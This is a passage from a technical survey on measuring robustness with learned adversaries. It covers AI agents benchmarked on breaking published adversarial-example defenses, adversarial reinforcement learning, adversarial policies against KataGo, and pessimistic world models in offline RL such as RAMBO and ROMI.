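RobustBench doesn't accept randomized models, and AutoAttack prints a warning when it detects one, although Boytsov and colleagues found the warning easy to miss. Two of the five warning signs would also have caught the severe masking that AutoAttack missed. Accuracy fell unusually slowly as the budget grew, and it didn't reach zero even when the attack could change every pixel by its full range. The milder masking from Parametric Noise Injection went undetected until someone averaged the gradients.

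### Automated evaluation in 2025 and 2026

*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts how broken defenses keep appearing. Each adaptive evaluation takes an expert's time, so some tools are meant to identify automatically which defenses need closer attention. Talluri's AUTO-ART framework screens networks with measurements that take little compute, including the FOSC convergence check, before it runs attacks that take more. Talluri reports that it was right in 92% of the cases where it flagged gradient masking. This figure doesn't measure how many masked networks the screening missed, and so far it comes only from the tool's developer.

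Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that tests this claim. An AI agent is given a defense's paper and code and has to produce adversarial examples that defeat the defense. A program can score the result by running the defense on those images, so success doesn't depend on anyone's judgment of the method.

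The benchmark includes 51 real implementations from 46 papers. Carlini and colleagues found 211 suitable papers with public code, but they couldn't get most of the code to run within a few hours. They added 24 simplified defenses from a self-study course to measure how much of the difficulty comes from messy research code.

An agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the course exercises but only 13% of the real defenses. The agent that did best on the real defenses broke 21% of them and 54% of the exercises. Giving the agents the published paper describing a successful attack on a defense didn't significantly improve their results, which suggests they struggled more with carrying out an attack than with thinking of one.

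These scores come from models available in early 2025, so they are a poor guide to what agents can do at the end of 2026. Even a score of 21% shows that AI can carry out some evaluations from start to finish. It doesn't directly refute the claim about adaptive attacks, because an agent might have succeeded without adapting its attack. Carlini and colleagues note that generic gradient-free search can defeat many defenses.

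Stronger agents could make it routine to attack every new defense in many ways, but even for a defense that survived, these attacks would give only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

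## Reinforcement learning against a learned adversary

A reinforcement learning agent acts many times in a row, so its worst case is a sequence of disturbances rather than the single damaging input that the inner search finds for a classifier. Researchers usually train a second agent to find this sequence, so the measured robustness depends on how well the second agent has learned.

An agent's policy π is its rule for choosing actions from what it observes. Each action earns a reward, and the return of one run, or episode, is the sum of the rewards:

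R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount γ is at most 1 and makes later rewards count for less. The value of a state is the expected return from that state onward. If J(π, ν) is the expected return of policy π when adversary ν interferes, then any adversary ν̂ that training produces satisfies

J(π, ν̂) ≥ min over ν of J(π, ν)

The expected return against a learned adversary is an upper bound on the worst-case return, just as robust accuracy under an attack is an upper bound on true robust accuracy.

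### Alternating updates

In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots against an adversary that pushes them. Their method, RARL, is a zero-sum game in which the adversary's reward is the negative of the agent's. The algorithm trains the agent for a number of episodes with the adversary fixed, then trains the adversary with the agent fixed, and repeats.

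The designer decides where the adversary can push. It pushes on the foot of Hopper, a one-legged robot, and on the torso and both feet of HalfCheetah, a two-dimensional, two-legged runner. In a task where a cart balances a pole, the adversary learned to push the pole further in the direction it was already leaning. When the cart was moving fast with the pole upright, the adversary pushed in the direction of travel, because the cart could have corrected a backward push by slowing down.

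Other adversaries change the agent's actions or observations. Pinto and colleagues also suggest letting the adversary alter the dynamics by changing friction or mass. In the planning method RAMBO, the adversary is the learned world model.

Without any disturbance at test time, the best RARL policy for the two-legged Walker2d scored 5,854, compared with 5,418 for ordinary training. On HalfCheetah, RARL scored 5,444 and ordinary training 5,093, while scores on three other tasks were almost the same. RARL policies also did better under changed friction and mass, and against new adversaries trained on the finished policies. The test against new adversaries is the most relevant, but its value depends on how strong those adversaries are.

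### Why the search is harder than PGD

PGD can compute the gradient of the loss at every step, but an adversary in reinforcement learning usually has to learn from episodes, and the damage it does may appear much later. Suppose the adversary can make the agent take action A or action B. Action A earns the agent nothing now but leads to a state worth 10, while action B earns 5 now and leads to a state worth 0. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, A is worth 9 to the agent and B is worth 5. The adversary should choose B, even though A does more immediate damage.

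Returns are also noisy. If their standard deviation across episodes is 1,000, which is common in these experiments, an average over 50 episodes still has a standard error of about 141. The adversary therefore needs many episodes to learn whether a change in its behavior helped.

Finally, the adversary is itself a trained network, with its own learning rates and random seed. If the agent wins every time, the adversary's returns are flat and may give it no signal about how to improve, much as PGD can stall on a flat loss surface.

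Designers have a practical reason to limit the adversary's strength during training. Pinto and colleagues warn that very large forces make learning unstable. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) notes that the adversary in RARL can also converge faster than the agent, which leads to overly aggressive disturbances.

### Swapping adversaries between seeds

Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, point out that a high return against the training adversary may only mean that the adversary is weak. They trained agents on Hopper, HalfCheetah and Ant against adversaries that add a disturbance to each action. The agent's actions range from −1 to 1, and the disturbance from −0.25 to 0.25.

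To test for overfitting, they repeated the training with different random seeds and tested each agent against the adversaries from the other runs, with 20 trials per pairing. Agents trained with a single adversary scored well against it and very badly against the adversaries from any other seed. Agents trained against three adversaries, with one drawn at random for each episode, held up against adversaries from other seeds too.

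The single-adversary result is good evidence that the policy's faults were hidden from the adversary it trained against. Those faults weren't hard to find, since running the same algorithm from another seed was enough to produce adversaries that exploited them.

Vinitsky and colleagues explain the result with a robot that walks east while the wind blows from the north or the south. If the adversary always sends a north wind, the robot learns to push against it and becomes vulnerable to a south wind. The earlier one-weight model, with a loss of (θ + δ)², shows the same behavior if δ is the wind and θ is the robot's correction. An adversary that always picks the same end of the range leaves a worst-case loss of 4. If the adversary then switches to the other end, the robot reverses its correction, and this cycle can repeat forever. Training against both winds equally gives θ = 0 and a loss of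 1 from either direction.

Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge another possible explanation, that the three adversaries were simply weaker. Every run had the same total amount of training, so each of the three got about a third of the experience. In reply, they cite tests that changed the friction of different body parts. The table gives average returns over ten seeds.

| Training | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Ant |
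|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 472 | 5,592 | 2,908 |
| One adversary | 913 | 5,664 | 3,206 |
| Three adversaries | 1,598 | 6,046 | 3,272 |
| Five adversaries | 1,565 | 6,406 | 3,203 |
| Random friction and mass | 1,636 | 3,656 | 3,613 |

Training with three adversaries gave a return 75% higher than training with one on Hopper, but only 7% higher on HalfCheetah and 2% higher on Ant. The reply is therefore convincing mainly for Hopper. The tests also varied friction instead of using an adversary, so they don't measure worst-case performance.

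A more direct check is to train new adversaries against each finished agent, as *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (2023) did with ten random seeds per agent. RARL agents coped fairly well with random noise in their actions, but agents trained against a group of adversaries did better against the new learned ones. When the algorithm updated the whole group instead of only the most damaging few, the agent did poorly even against the worst adversary in its own group.

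### The best observation adversary

An adversary can act like a faulty sensor, changing what the agent observes but not the true state. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) use the fact that when the agent's policy is fixed, finding the best such adversary is another decision problem.

From the adversary's point of view, a fixed agent is part of the environment. In state s, the adversary's action is to choose the observation ŝ that the agent will see. The agent responds with action a with probability π(a | ŝ), and the environment then moves to a new state s′. The combined probability of reaching s′ is

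p̂(s′ | s, ŝ) = Σₐ π(a | ŝ) p(s′ | s, a)

The adversary's reward is the negative of the agent's, with a large penalty for any observation outside the perturbation budget. The adversary's problem is an ordinary Markov decision process whose optimal policy is the worst-case adversary. Standard methods can compute that policy exactly if the problem is small.

Zhang and colleagues studied an agent on a grid with a target and several traps. The agent's policy was optimal for true observations, but an adversary that could misreport the agent's position by one cell repeatedly steered it into traps. The policy used no neural network, so masked gradients and network errors played no part in this failure. The agent failed because it had only learned to act on true observations. A policy that remembers past observations could almost eliminate the adversary's effect.

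For larger problems, Zhang and colleagues trained the adversary with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. PPO needs no gradients from the agent, so masked gradients alone can't prevent the adversary from learning. But because the adversary is a neural network, it is no longer guaranteed to be optimal.

They compared this learned attack with several older ones. One, MAD, uses gradients to find the observation that changes the agent's next action most. Another, Robust Sarsa (RS), first trains a network to estimate the value of actions, then uses that network to guide the attack. The table shows average returns for ordinary PPO agents and for SA-PPO agents, which are trained to act similarly on similar observations.

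| Agent | No attack | MAD | RS | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, PPO | 3,167 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 |
| Hopper, SA-PPO | 3,705 | 2,652 | 1,130 | 1,076 |
| Walker2d, PPO | 4,472 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 |
| Walker2d, SA-PPO | 4,487 | 3,668 | 3,808 | 2,908 |
| Ant, PPO | 5,687 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 |
| Ant, SA-PPO | 4,292 | 4,662 | 3,412 | 2,511 |
| HalfCheetah, PPO | 7,117 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 |
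| HalfCheetah, SA-PPO | 3,632 | 3,624 | 3,283 | 3,028 |

The learned attack did the most damage in every row. On Ant and HalfCheetah, RS brought the ordinary agent nearly to a stop, while the learned adversary made it walk backward. MAD left the SA-PPO agent on Ant with a higher return than it had without an attack, so a large change in the next action is evidently a poor predictor of long-term damage.

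Zhang and colleagues didn't put the same effort into each attack. They tried 30 settings of RS and 100 to 200 learned adversaries per agent, and reported the most damaging of each. Even so, RS did more damage than the learned attack on 5 of the 28 agents in their full results. An optimal adversary would do at least as much damage as any other attack, so some of the learned adversaries were probably well short of optimal, although noise may explain part of the difference.

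Zhang and colleagues also trained agents in alternation with such an adversary, a method they call ATLA. On Ant, an ATLA agent without memory scored 4,894 with no attack and 33 under the strongest attack. Adding memory and SA-PPO's smoothness penalty raised the score under attack to 3,765. They attribute the memoryless agent's low score to the network's sensitivity to small input changes. Another possible cause is a weak training adversary, since it has to learn how to perturb all 111 numbers in an Ant observation. Zhang and colleagues write that the version without memory beat SA-PPO on Hopper and Walker2d, but their reported scores show the reverse, with 976 against 1,076 on Hopper and 2,213 against 2,908 on Walker2d.

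### Thousands of attackers per agent

In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) tested whether the settings that make an adversary strong against one agent also work against another. They trained agents with six defenses and attacked each agent with 432 settings of PA-AD, an attack in which the adversary picks a harmful action and a gradient step finds an observation that leads the agent to take it. They then compared the strongest 5% of settings (about 22) against each defense and found very little overlap between defenses.

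A researcher who tunes an adversary on one agent and reuses the settings against a new defense may therefore overestimate that defense's robustness. Other settings of the same attack succeed, so the problem is a weak adversary and need not involve gradient masking.

Andam and colleagues therefore used 2,328 learned attackers per agent, where earlier work typically used 30 to 200. These were 1,296 PA-AD attackers (the 432 settings with three seeds each), 600 of the type Zhang and colleagues introduced, and 432 RS attackers. They ran each attack for 1,000 episodes. The table gives each agent's return without an attack and under the strongest attacker.

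| Defense | HalfCheetah: no attack | Worst | Hopper: no attack | Worst | Walker2d: no attack | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-Reg | 4,903 | 3,796 | 3,555 | 1,129 | 6,129 | 401 |
| Radial | 4,054 | 4,028 | 3,487 | 859 | 3,114 | 543 |
| SA-ATLA | 5,401 | 343 | 3,261 | 869 | 6,132 | 222 |
| PA-ATLA | 4,294 | 1,934 | 3,106 | 615 | 5,781 | 1,624 |
| WocaR-RL | 5,666 | −89 | 3,317 | 596 | 6,403 | 185 |
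| Advis | 4,781 | 4,111 | 2,600 | 1,569 | 4,627 | 2,155 |

SA-Reg is the smoothness penalty used in SA-PPO, and SA-ATLA is Zhang and colleagues' alternating training. PA-ATLA trains against PA-AD attackers. Bounds on the policy's outputs are used by Radial, WocaR-RL and Advis, which is Andam and colleagues' own method.

WocaR-RL has the highest return without an attack on HalfCheetah and Walker2d, but the lowest worst-case return on all three tasks. It is less clear how much the extra attackers changed the ranking from earlier papers, because Andam and colleagues retrained every defense without the SA-Reg penalty that earlier papers had added to some of them. The closest comparison with earlier papers is between SA-PPO and ATLA without memory. SA-PPO scores higher on all three tasks in both Zhang and colleagues' results and the new ones. On Walker2d, though, SA-PPO's score fell from 2,908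 to 401 and ATLA's from 2,213 to 222. The simulator version and the length of training also differ, so the attackers may not account for the whole drop.

Comparing attacks on the same agents avoids these problems. On Walker2d, PA-ATLA kept a return of 3,737 under the PA-AD attackers and 4,701 under the type of attacker from Zhang and colleagues. Without the RS attackers, it would have ranked first, well ahead of Advis at 2,155, but they cut its return to 1,624 and put Advis in front. PA-ATLA may have adapted to the kind of adversary it trained against, although RS was also the strongest attack on several other agents.

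Rare failures are another reason to use many attackers. Andam and colleagues find that, on Walker2d, Advis does better than SA-Reg when results are averaged over the worst 2% of attackers or fewer, while SA-Reg does better when they are averaged over a larger share. If only 2% of settings can break an agent, 30 randomly chosen settings have a 55% chance of missing all of them, and 200 have about a 2% chance.

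Andam and colleagues also found a weak inner search in the training code for SA-Reg. The penalty depends on how much the policy's output can change when the observation does. The search for the largest change starts at the original observation, where both the difference and its gradient are zero. Random noise is supposed to move the search away from that point, but a programming error left the noise too weak early in training. Most later projects built on this code and inherited the error. One step of a different method found larger changes than ten steps of the standard search.

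### Approximate exploitability

In a two-player zero-sum game, the worst-case opponent for a policy π is called its best response, b(π). If v* is the value that perfect play guarantees and v(π, b(π)) is what the policy gets against its best response, then its exploitability is

δ(π) = v* − v(π, b(π))

*Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart et al., 2020) replaces the exact best response with one learned through reinforcement learning and tree search. The learned opponent can't outperform the exact best response, so its performance gives a lower bound on exploitability.

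In small games, the researchers could compare the bound with the exact value. With neural networks, the learned opponents recovered 94–97% of that value in Liar's Dice and 86–93% in Leduc poker, a game with very few cards. When an exact calculation is feasible, it is also much faster. For Leduc poker it took 30 microseconds, compared with 150 seconds for the learned opponent.

Results for a version of Texas hold'em poker show that a learned opponent can exploit some players much more fully than others. Against a player who acts at random, the learned opponent won 8.71 of a possible 8.80 big blinds (a unit of betting) per game, while a search designed for poker won 5.69. Against a player who always calls, the learned opponent won only 1.61 of a possible 2.33, while the poker search won 2.31. Always calling is a simple fixed rule that involves no masking, so the learned opponent's shortfall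 comes from its search.

In chess, the method beat an AlphaZero-style agent after 50,000 batches of training, but not the same agent after 100,000 or more. Timbers and colleagues think the adversary failed against the later agent because it never won and therefore never learned how to win. Results against the chess program Stockfish support this explanation. The agent couldn't beat Stockfish above level 5, and without search its network couldn't beat even level 0, so opponents that could beat the agent almost certainly existed.

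### Adversarial policies in Go

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, dealt with the missing signal by starting their adversary against easier opponents. Their target was KataGo, the strongest openly available Go program. The adversary first played against early versions of KataGo's network, then later ones, and then versions that searched more before each move. Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions the program considers per move.

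When KataGo played without search, the first adversary won 99.9% of games by tricking it into passing too early, which ended the game. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that prevented such passes and repeated the attack. The new adversary won all 1,048 games against the defended program without search, and 95.7% of games when the program used 4,096 visits, enough to make it much stronger than the best human players. The adversary won by luring KataGo into forming a ring of stones that it could capture. It also beat the original program in 72% of games when that program used 10 million visits.

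Both adversaries lose to amateur players, so they beat KataGo by exploiting a specific fault in it, not by playing better Go. KataGo had learned by playing against itself, and nothing led an opponent with the same habits to exploit that fault.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defenses. The first was the work of KataGo's developer, who had added positions from the ring attack to the program's training data. For the second, they trained another version of KataGo through nine rounds of alternating attack and defense. For the third, they built a program on a different kind of network, a vision transformer. New adversaries beat all three. The last column of the table gives the adversary's total training compute as a share of the target's.

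| Target | Adversary | Target's visits | Adversary wins | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Large ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Large ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | Ninth-round adversary | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | Ninth-round adversary | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | New adversary | 512 | 81% | 5% |
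| Vision transformer | Adapted ring attack | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The gift adversary found a different fault, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit. The other attacks in the table are all variants of the ring. People find these variants about equally easy to defend against, but a program trained on one often failed against the next.

The alternating training produced a clear example of a weak adversary. The targets from rounds five, six and eight seemed fairly robust against the adversaries trained to beat them, but the ninth-round adversary beat all three, even when the targets searched extensively. Tseng and colleagues conclude that these targets were no more robust than the final one, and that the adversaries trained against them had become stuck in local minima.

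The final target also shows how much a measurement can depend on the adversary. At 4,096 visits, the new adversary in the table stopped improving at a 4% win rate, while the ninth-round adversary won 59% of games against the same program. An evaluator with only the first result would have thought the program was nearly safe.

Alternating training had also made the remaining fault harder to find. Against the original KataGo, the first ring adversary quickly learned to win at higher visit counts, but two new adversaries trained against the final target both failed to do so. This is the closest parallel in these experiments to gradient masking in a classifier, since training made the usual search less effective without removing the fault. It isn't strictly gradient masking, because the adversaries never used the target's gradients, and training probably removed some weaknesses as well.

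Finding attacks took 18 times as much compute as training the defenses against them. The final target beat all eight adversaries from the earlier rounds, but eight variants of the ring attack were too few for it to learn the general pattern.

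## Planning against an adversarially trained world model

The adversaries that beat KataGo could play real games against it. An agent that learns only from a fixed set of records cannot interact with its environment, so it often practices in a learned world model. Some methods train this model as an adversary to lower the agent's return while still fitting the records. They use the lowest value that this training finds in place of the true worst case.

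### Model exploitation

Offline reinforcement learning starts from a dataset of transitions, each with a state, an action, a reward and the next state. A model-based method fits a world model to these transitions, usually by maximizing their probability under the model, and then trains a policy inside the model. The model can be badly wrong about states and actions that the dataset doesn't cover. Since training favors actions with high predicted returns, it also favors actions whose returns the model overestimates. This is model exploitation, which *RENEW* (2026) calls the central vulnerability of model-based reinforcement learning.

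*RAMBO-RL* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2022) gives a one-dimensional example. Actions range from −1 to 1 and a higher next state is better, but the dataset contains only actions between −0.3 and 0.3. The best of these is 0.3. The fitted model has no data outside this range and happens to predict the best next state for an action near 1, so a standard algorithm picks an action that never appears in the dataset.

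A more accurate model reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines two models as exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, that they rank in opposite orders:

V(π, m) > V(π′, m) and V(π′, m′) > V(π, m′)

Here V(π, m) is the expected discounted return of policy π in world model m. The paper proves that, if policies may change over time, any two models that don't rank all policies identically will rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, provided neither model makes every policy equally good. The proof establishes only that such a pair exists, and choosing the worse policy may lose very little return. The paper also derives a planning horizon within which a relaxed form of exploitation cannot occur.

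Some planners seem to avoid the problem. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports only small differences between predicted and actual returns on a simulated pendulum task, over three seeds with ten episodes each. This is probably because the planner plans only a few steps ahead and replans at every step.

### The worst model in an uncertainty set

A more cautious approach is to judge each policy by the worst model that is consistent with the data. Uehara and Sun (2021), in *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage*, wrote this as a maximin problem:

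π = arg max over π of min over m ∈ U of V(π, m)

The uncertainty set U contains every model that stays close to the fitted model m̂ on the dataset:

U = { m : average over the data of TV( m̂(· | s, a), m(· | s, a) )² ≤ ξ }

The total variation distance TV is the largest difference between the probabilities that two models give to the same event, so it lies between 0 and 1. With ξ = 0.01, a model can shift a tenth of m̂'s probability at every recorded state and action, or disagree completely with m̂ at 1% of them. The model can predict anything for states and actions outside the data. A policy that reaches them gets a very low worst-case value, so the maximization favors policies that stay within the data.

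Uehara and Sun proved that an exact solution performs nearly as well as any policy that the data cover. With high probability, every comparison policy π′ satisfies

V(π′, m\*) − V(π, m\*) ≤ c · √C · √B / (1 − γ)²

where m\* is the real environment, c is a constant, and B depends on the complexity of the model class, the size of the uncertainty set and the amount of data. C measures how well the data cover π′. It is at most the largest ratio between how often π′ uses a state-action pair and how often that pair occurs in the data. If π′ spends 20% of its time on a pair that makes up 1% of the data, this ratio is at least 20. The theorem also assumes that the class of models contains the real environment.

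The guarantee is loose at common settings. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the discounted return is at most 100, but the bound's 1/(1 − γ)² factor is 10,000. The bound is uninformative unless c · √C · √B is below 0.01.

Rigter and colleagues also state a simpler result, which holds for any policy with high probability:

min over m ∈ U of V(π, m) ≤ V(π, m\*)

If U contains the real environment and the planner finds the exact minimum of the policy's average return over U, that minimum is a guaranteed lower bound on the policy's average return in the real environment. The bound is available before anyone runs the policy.

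### How RAMBO searches for the worst model

Robust dynamic programming can find the worst model exactly in some small problems, but not in the large continuous ones that Rigter and colleagues wanted to solve. Their algorithm, RAMBO, uses RARL's alternating updates but makes the world model the adversary.

The model's update relies on what they call the model gradient:

∇_φ V = E[ ( r + γV(s′) − Q(s, a) ) · ∇_φ log m_φ(s′, r | s, a) ]

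Here φ stands for the model's weights and Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s. The expression in parentheses is positive when a simulated outcome is better than expected. Gradient descent on V makes such outcomes less likely and worse-than-expected outcomes more likely. Suppose the model assigns equal probability to two next states with values 10 and 0, with no immediate reward and γ = 0.9. Then Q is 4.5 and the expression is 4.5 for the good state and −4.5 for the bad one, so the update shifts probability from the good state to the bad one.

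Nothing in this rule keeps the model realistic, so the full loss includes a term for how well the model fits the data:

loss(φ) = λ · V(π, m_φ) − average over the data of log m_φ(s′, r | s, a)

The weight λ sets the balance. Rigter and colleagues used 0.0003 in most of their benchmark runs and 0 in the others.

Training begins by fitting seven networks to the data and keeping the five that do best on held-out transitions. The algorithm then repeats these steps 2,000 times:

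1. Simulate short rollouts from recorded states, using the current policy and model.
2. Make 1,000 updates to the policy and to its critic, the network that estimates Q. Half the training data are real transitions and half are simulated.
3. Make 1,000 updates to the model. Each uses 256 real transitions for the fit and 256 simulated ones for the value.

After 15 iterations in the one-dimensional example, the model predicted poor outcomes for untried actions, and the policy had settled near 0.3. This pessimism takes time to develop. In a similar small problem, the critic still overestimated untried actions after 5 iterations but no longer did so by iteration 50. Both demonstrations used λ = 0.03, 100 times the benchmark weight, so they don't show how pessimistic the benchmark models became.

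### Gaps between the theorem and the algorithm

The guarantees apply to the exact maximin problem, and RAMBO departs from it in several ways.

| | Theory | RAMBO |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on the model | A constraint with radius ξ | A penalty with a fixed weight |
| Measure of fit | Total variation distance from the fitted model | Likelihood of the recorded transitions |
| Inner search | Exact minimum | Gradient steps that alternate with the policy's |
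| Simulated experience | Unlimited length | Rollouts of 2 or 5 steps |
| Value of the policy | Exact | One learned critic, which agent and adversary share |

The usual way to handle the constraint is to introduce a multiplier μ and solve

max over μ ≥ 0 of min over φ of V(π, m_φ) + μ( D(φ) − ξ )

where D(φ) is the model's average squared distance from the fitted one. The multiplier should rise whenever the model is too far away. Rigter and colleagues fixed it instead, because this worked well with little tuning, and the radius ξ then drops out of the problem. An exact minimizer of V + μD would still be the worst model within some radius, namely the distance at which it ended up. But nobody chose that radius to include the real environment, and it can change whenever the policy does.

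Using likelihood instead of total variation distance changes which models the search can reach. Total variation distance never exceeds 1, so U includes models that are extremely wrong on a small share of the data. The likelihood penalty is unbounded, and for the Gaussian distributions that RAMBO's networks predict, it grows with the square of the error. The search will therefore tend to avoid some very damaging models in U.

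When rollouts are short, most of the estimated value comes from the critic. With γ = 0.99 and a constant reward, the first five steps contribute only 5% of the total value, and the critic supplies the rest. Half of the critic's training data come from the real environment, so its estimate is not exactly the policy's value in the adversarial model.

An error in the shared critic could also mislead both the agent and the adversary. Suppose the critic values a state at 8 when the policy's true return from there is 2. The agent heads for that state, while the adversary makes it less likely because the critic rates it as good for the agent. More simulated experience might correct the critic, but only if the rollouts reach the state and the model is accurate there. PGD doesn't have this problem, because it can run the classifier on the input it found and compute the exact loss.

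### Errors in both directions

Suppose a policy has a value of 7 under RAMBO's final model, 2 under the worst model in U, and 4 in reality. The lower-bound result holds, since 2 is less than 4, but it applies to the exact minimum, so it would be false to report 7 as a guaranteed return.

The same error can lead the planner to choose the wrong policy. Suppose a second policy has an exact worst-case value of 5, which the search finds, and would earn 6 in reality. The planner compares the first policy's 7 with the second's 5, chooses the first, and earns 4 instead of 6.

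A weak attack on a classifier fails in the same way, but PGD can only make the worst case look too mild, because projection keeps it inside the allowed set. RAMBO has no projection, so if the penalty is too weak to hold the model near the data, the model can leave U, and the policy's value in that model can be lower than the true minimum over U. The planner might report 0 where the worst case is 2, and reject a good policy because of an environment inconsistent with the data.

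An attack on a classifier makes this second kind of error only if the code has a bug, as in the audit that let image changes exceed 8/255. With a soft penalty, the error can occur even when the code is correct. The table also includes a third case, in which the search is exact but the uncertainty set leaves out the real environment.

| What goes wrong | Reported value | Worst value in the set | Real value | Is the reported value a lower bound? |
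|---|---|---|---|---|
| The search misses the worst model | 7 | 2 | 4 | No |
| The search leaves the set | 0 | 2 | 4 | Yes, but needlessly low |
| The set omits the real environment | 5 | 5 | 4 | No |

The first two errors can partly cancel each other out, so a reported value close to the true worst case isn't evidence of a good search. Errors in the critic can also raise or lower the reported value. The third case has no close parallel in the classifier tests, where the evaluator attacks the real network and the threat model defines the allowed changes.

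An evaluator could make the error one-sided again by choosing ξ, measuring each candidate model's distance from the fitted one, and discarding those outside the set. The evaluator would then run long simulated episodes in the remaining models instead of using the critic's estimate. Apart from sampling noise, the lowest value found would be an upper bound on the true minimum, so it still wouldn't be a guaranteed return.

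### What RAMBO's benchmark scores show

Rigter and colleagues tested RAMBO on D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets on which a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. Over 12 datasets from three robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator, RAMBO's scores totaled 826, while the best earlier method in their comparison totaled 773. Without the adversarial updates, RAMBO's total was 694.

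The drop from 826 to 694 probably overstates the adversary's contribution. For each dataset, the RAMBO paper tested policies from three settings in the real environment and reported the best score. One setting had λ = 0, which means no adversary. It scored best on four of the 12 datasets, and those four scores are included in RAMBO's total.

Their full results allow a more even comparison, in which all rollouts are five steps long and the adversary is either always on or always off. The table shows each robot's total score across its four datasets.

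| Robot | Adversary on (λ = 0.0003) | Adversary off (λ = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 278 | 273 |
| Hopper | 291 | 177 |
| Walker2d | 171 | 234 |
| Total | 740 | 684 |

The adversary helped a great deal on Hopper, made little difference on HalfCheetah and seems to have done harm on Walker2d. The harm on Walker2d could be due to chance, because scores on some of its datasets varied widely between seeds.

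Even a large and consistent gain wouldn't test the worst-case claim, because the benchmark measures return in a single environment. A policy can do well there and still fail in another environment that fits the data equally well. Its score also doesn't show whether the adversary came close to the worst model.

To choose settings without using the real environment, Rigter and colleagues computed the critic's average value at the end of training plus the variance of that average over the last 100 iterations. In stable runs on Walker2d, the sum was between about 260 and 520. In the five-step runs with the adversary on, it reached 4.3 million, 20 million and 120 million on three of the four datasets. Two of the runs without the adversary were also unstable. Estimates this unstable are useless as lower bounds, although the sum doesn't show whether they were too high or too low.

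RAMBO scored only 67 in total on six tasks in which a four-legged robot must navigate a maze, while the best method without a world model scored 378. Rigter (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, notes that planning for the worst case should have kept the policy within the data. Other researchers had suggested that model-based methods leave the data on these tasks and drive the robot into the walls.

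Rigter suggests that the adversarial training may have been too slow. States and actions in the maze tasks together have more than 50 dimensions, compared with about 20 in the other benchmarks, so the model has to become pessimistic over a much larger space. If this is right, RAMBO failed on the mazes because its inner search was weak. Rigter proposes inspecting the policy's trajectories as a first check, but leaves this for future work.

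### The penalty weight and ROMI

In *Model-Based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning*, Qiao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested how RAMBO responds to λ, the weight on its adversarial term, on nine D4RL datasets. Weights of 0, 0.0003 and 0.005 gave almost the same value estimates and scores. At 0.05 and 0.1, the value estimates diverged to extremely negative numbers and performance collapsed. The gradient of the adversarial term exploded on two of the nine datasets at 0.05 and on seven at 0.1.

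In these runs, the usual weight of 0.0003 had almost no effect on the planner's caution. This is hard to reconcile with the large gain on Hopper that Rigter and colleagues found at the same weight. The two teams used different code, and the RAMBO runs in the newer paper's benchmark comparison lasted 1 million steps instead of 2 million, which would give a slow adversary less time to change the model.

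The extremely low values at higher weights don't prove that the model had left U. U places no limit on predictions outside the data, so the exact minimum can also be very low for a policy that goes there. In the theory, rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the value can't fall below zero, but RAMBO's learned rewards follow a Gaussian distribution, which has no lower limit.

Qiao and colleagues propose a different search, called ROMI. For each recorded transition, the algorithm adds random noise of scale ξ to the next state s′ to produce N nearby states. It evaluates the critic at each one and takes the lowest value as a target. The model's loss is the squared difference between this target and the value of the next state that the model predicts:

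loss = average over the data of ( E[V(ŝ′)] − min over i of V(s̃ᵢ) )²

For example, if three sampled states have values 6, 5 and 3, the target is 3. A model that predicts a next state with value 6 then has a loss of 9.

If the samples stay within distance ξ of s′, the lowest sampled value can't be below the true minimum, so the search for the target again has a one-sided error. But random sampling is a weak search method in many dimensions. Suppose the state has 17 numbers, as in HalfCheetah, the value is linear near s′, and each sample lies at distance ξ in a random direction. On average, the best of 10 samples then achieves a little over a third of the largest possible drop in value, and the best of 30 achieves about half. A single step against the critic's gradient would achieve the full drop.

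Qiao and colleagues used N = 10 samples. On six datasets, average scores were 98.5 with 10 samples, 99.2 with 20 and 99.1 with 30. This suggests that the return doesn't depend much on N, but it doesn't show that ten samples come close to the worst next state.

The uncertainty set is also smaller than in the theory. The paper starts from a limit on how far the model may move the next state on average (the Wasserstein distance) and replaces it with the same limit on every next state. If the value falls steeply near one possible next state and is flat near another, an adversary with the average limit can move only the first, and farther than the per-state limit allows, which lowers the expected value more.

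ROMI uses the target only indirectly. It fits the model to real transitions, each weighted between 0.5 and 2, and a second network adjusts the weights to reduce the loss above. Training can therefore emphasize unfavorable transitions, but it never uses invented ones. This limits how pessimistic the model can become, and it probably helps explain why training on HalfCheetah stayed stable for ξ from 0.01 to 10.

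ROMI performed better than RAMBO, with a total of 953.5 on the 12 D4RL datasets compared with 804.1 in the same paper. Larger values of ξ also lowered the value estimates in the expected order. However, the theorem in the paper allows the estimate Q̂ to err in both directions:

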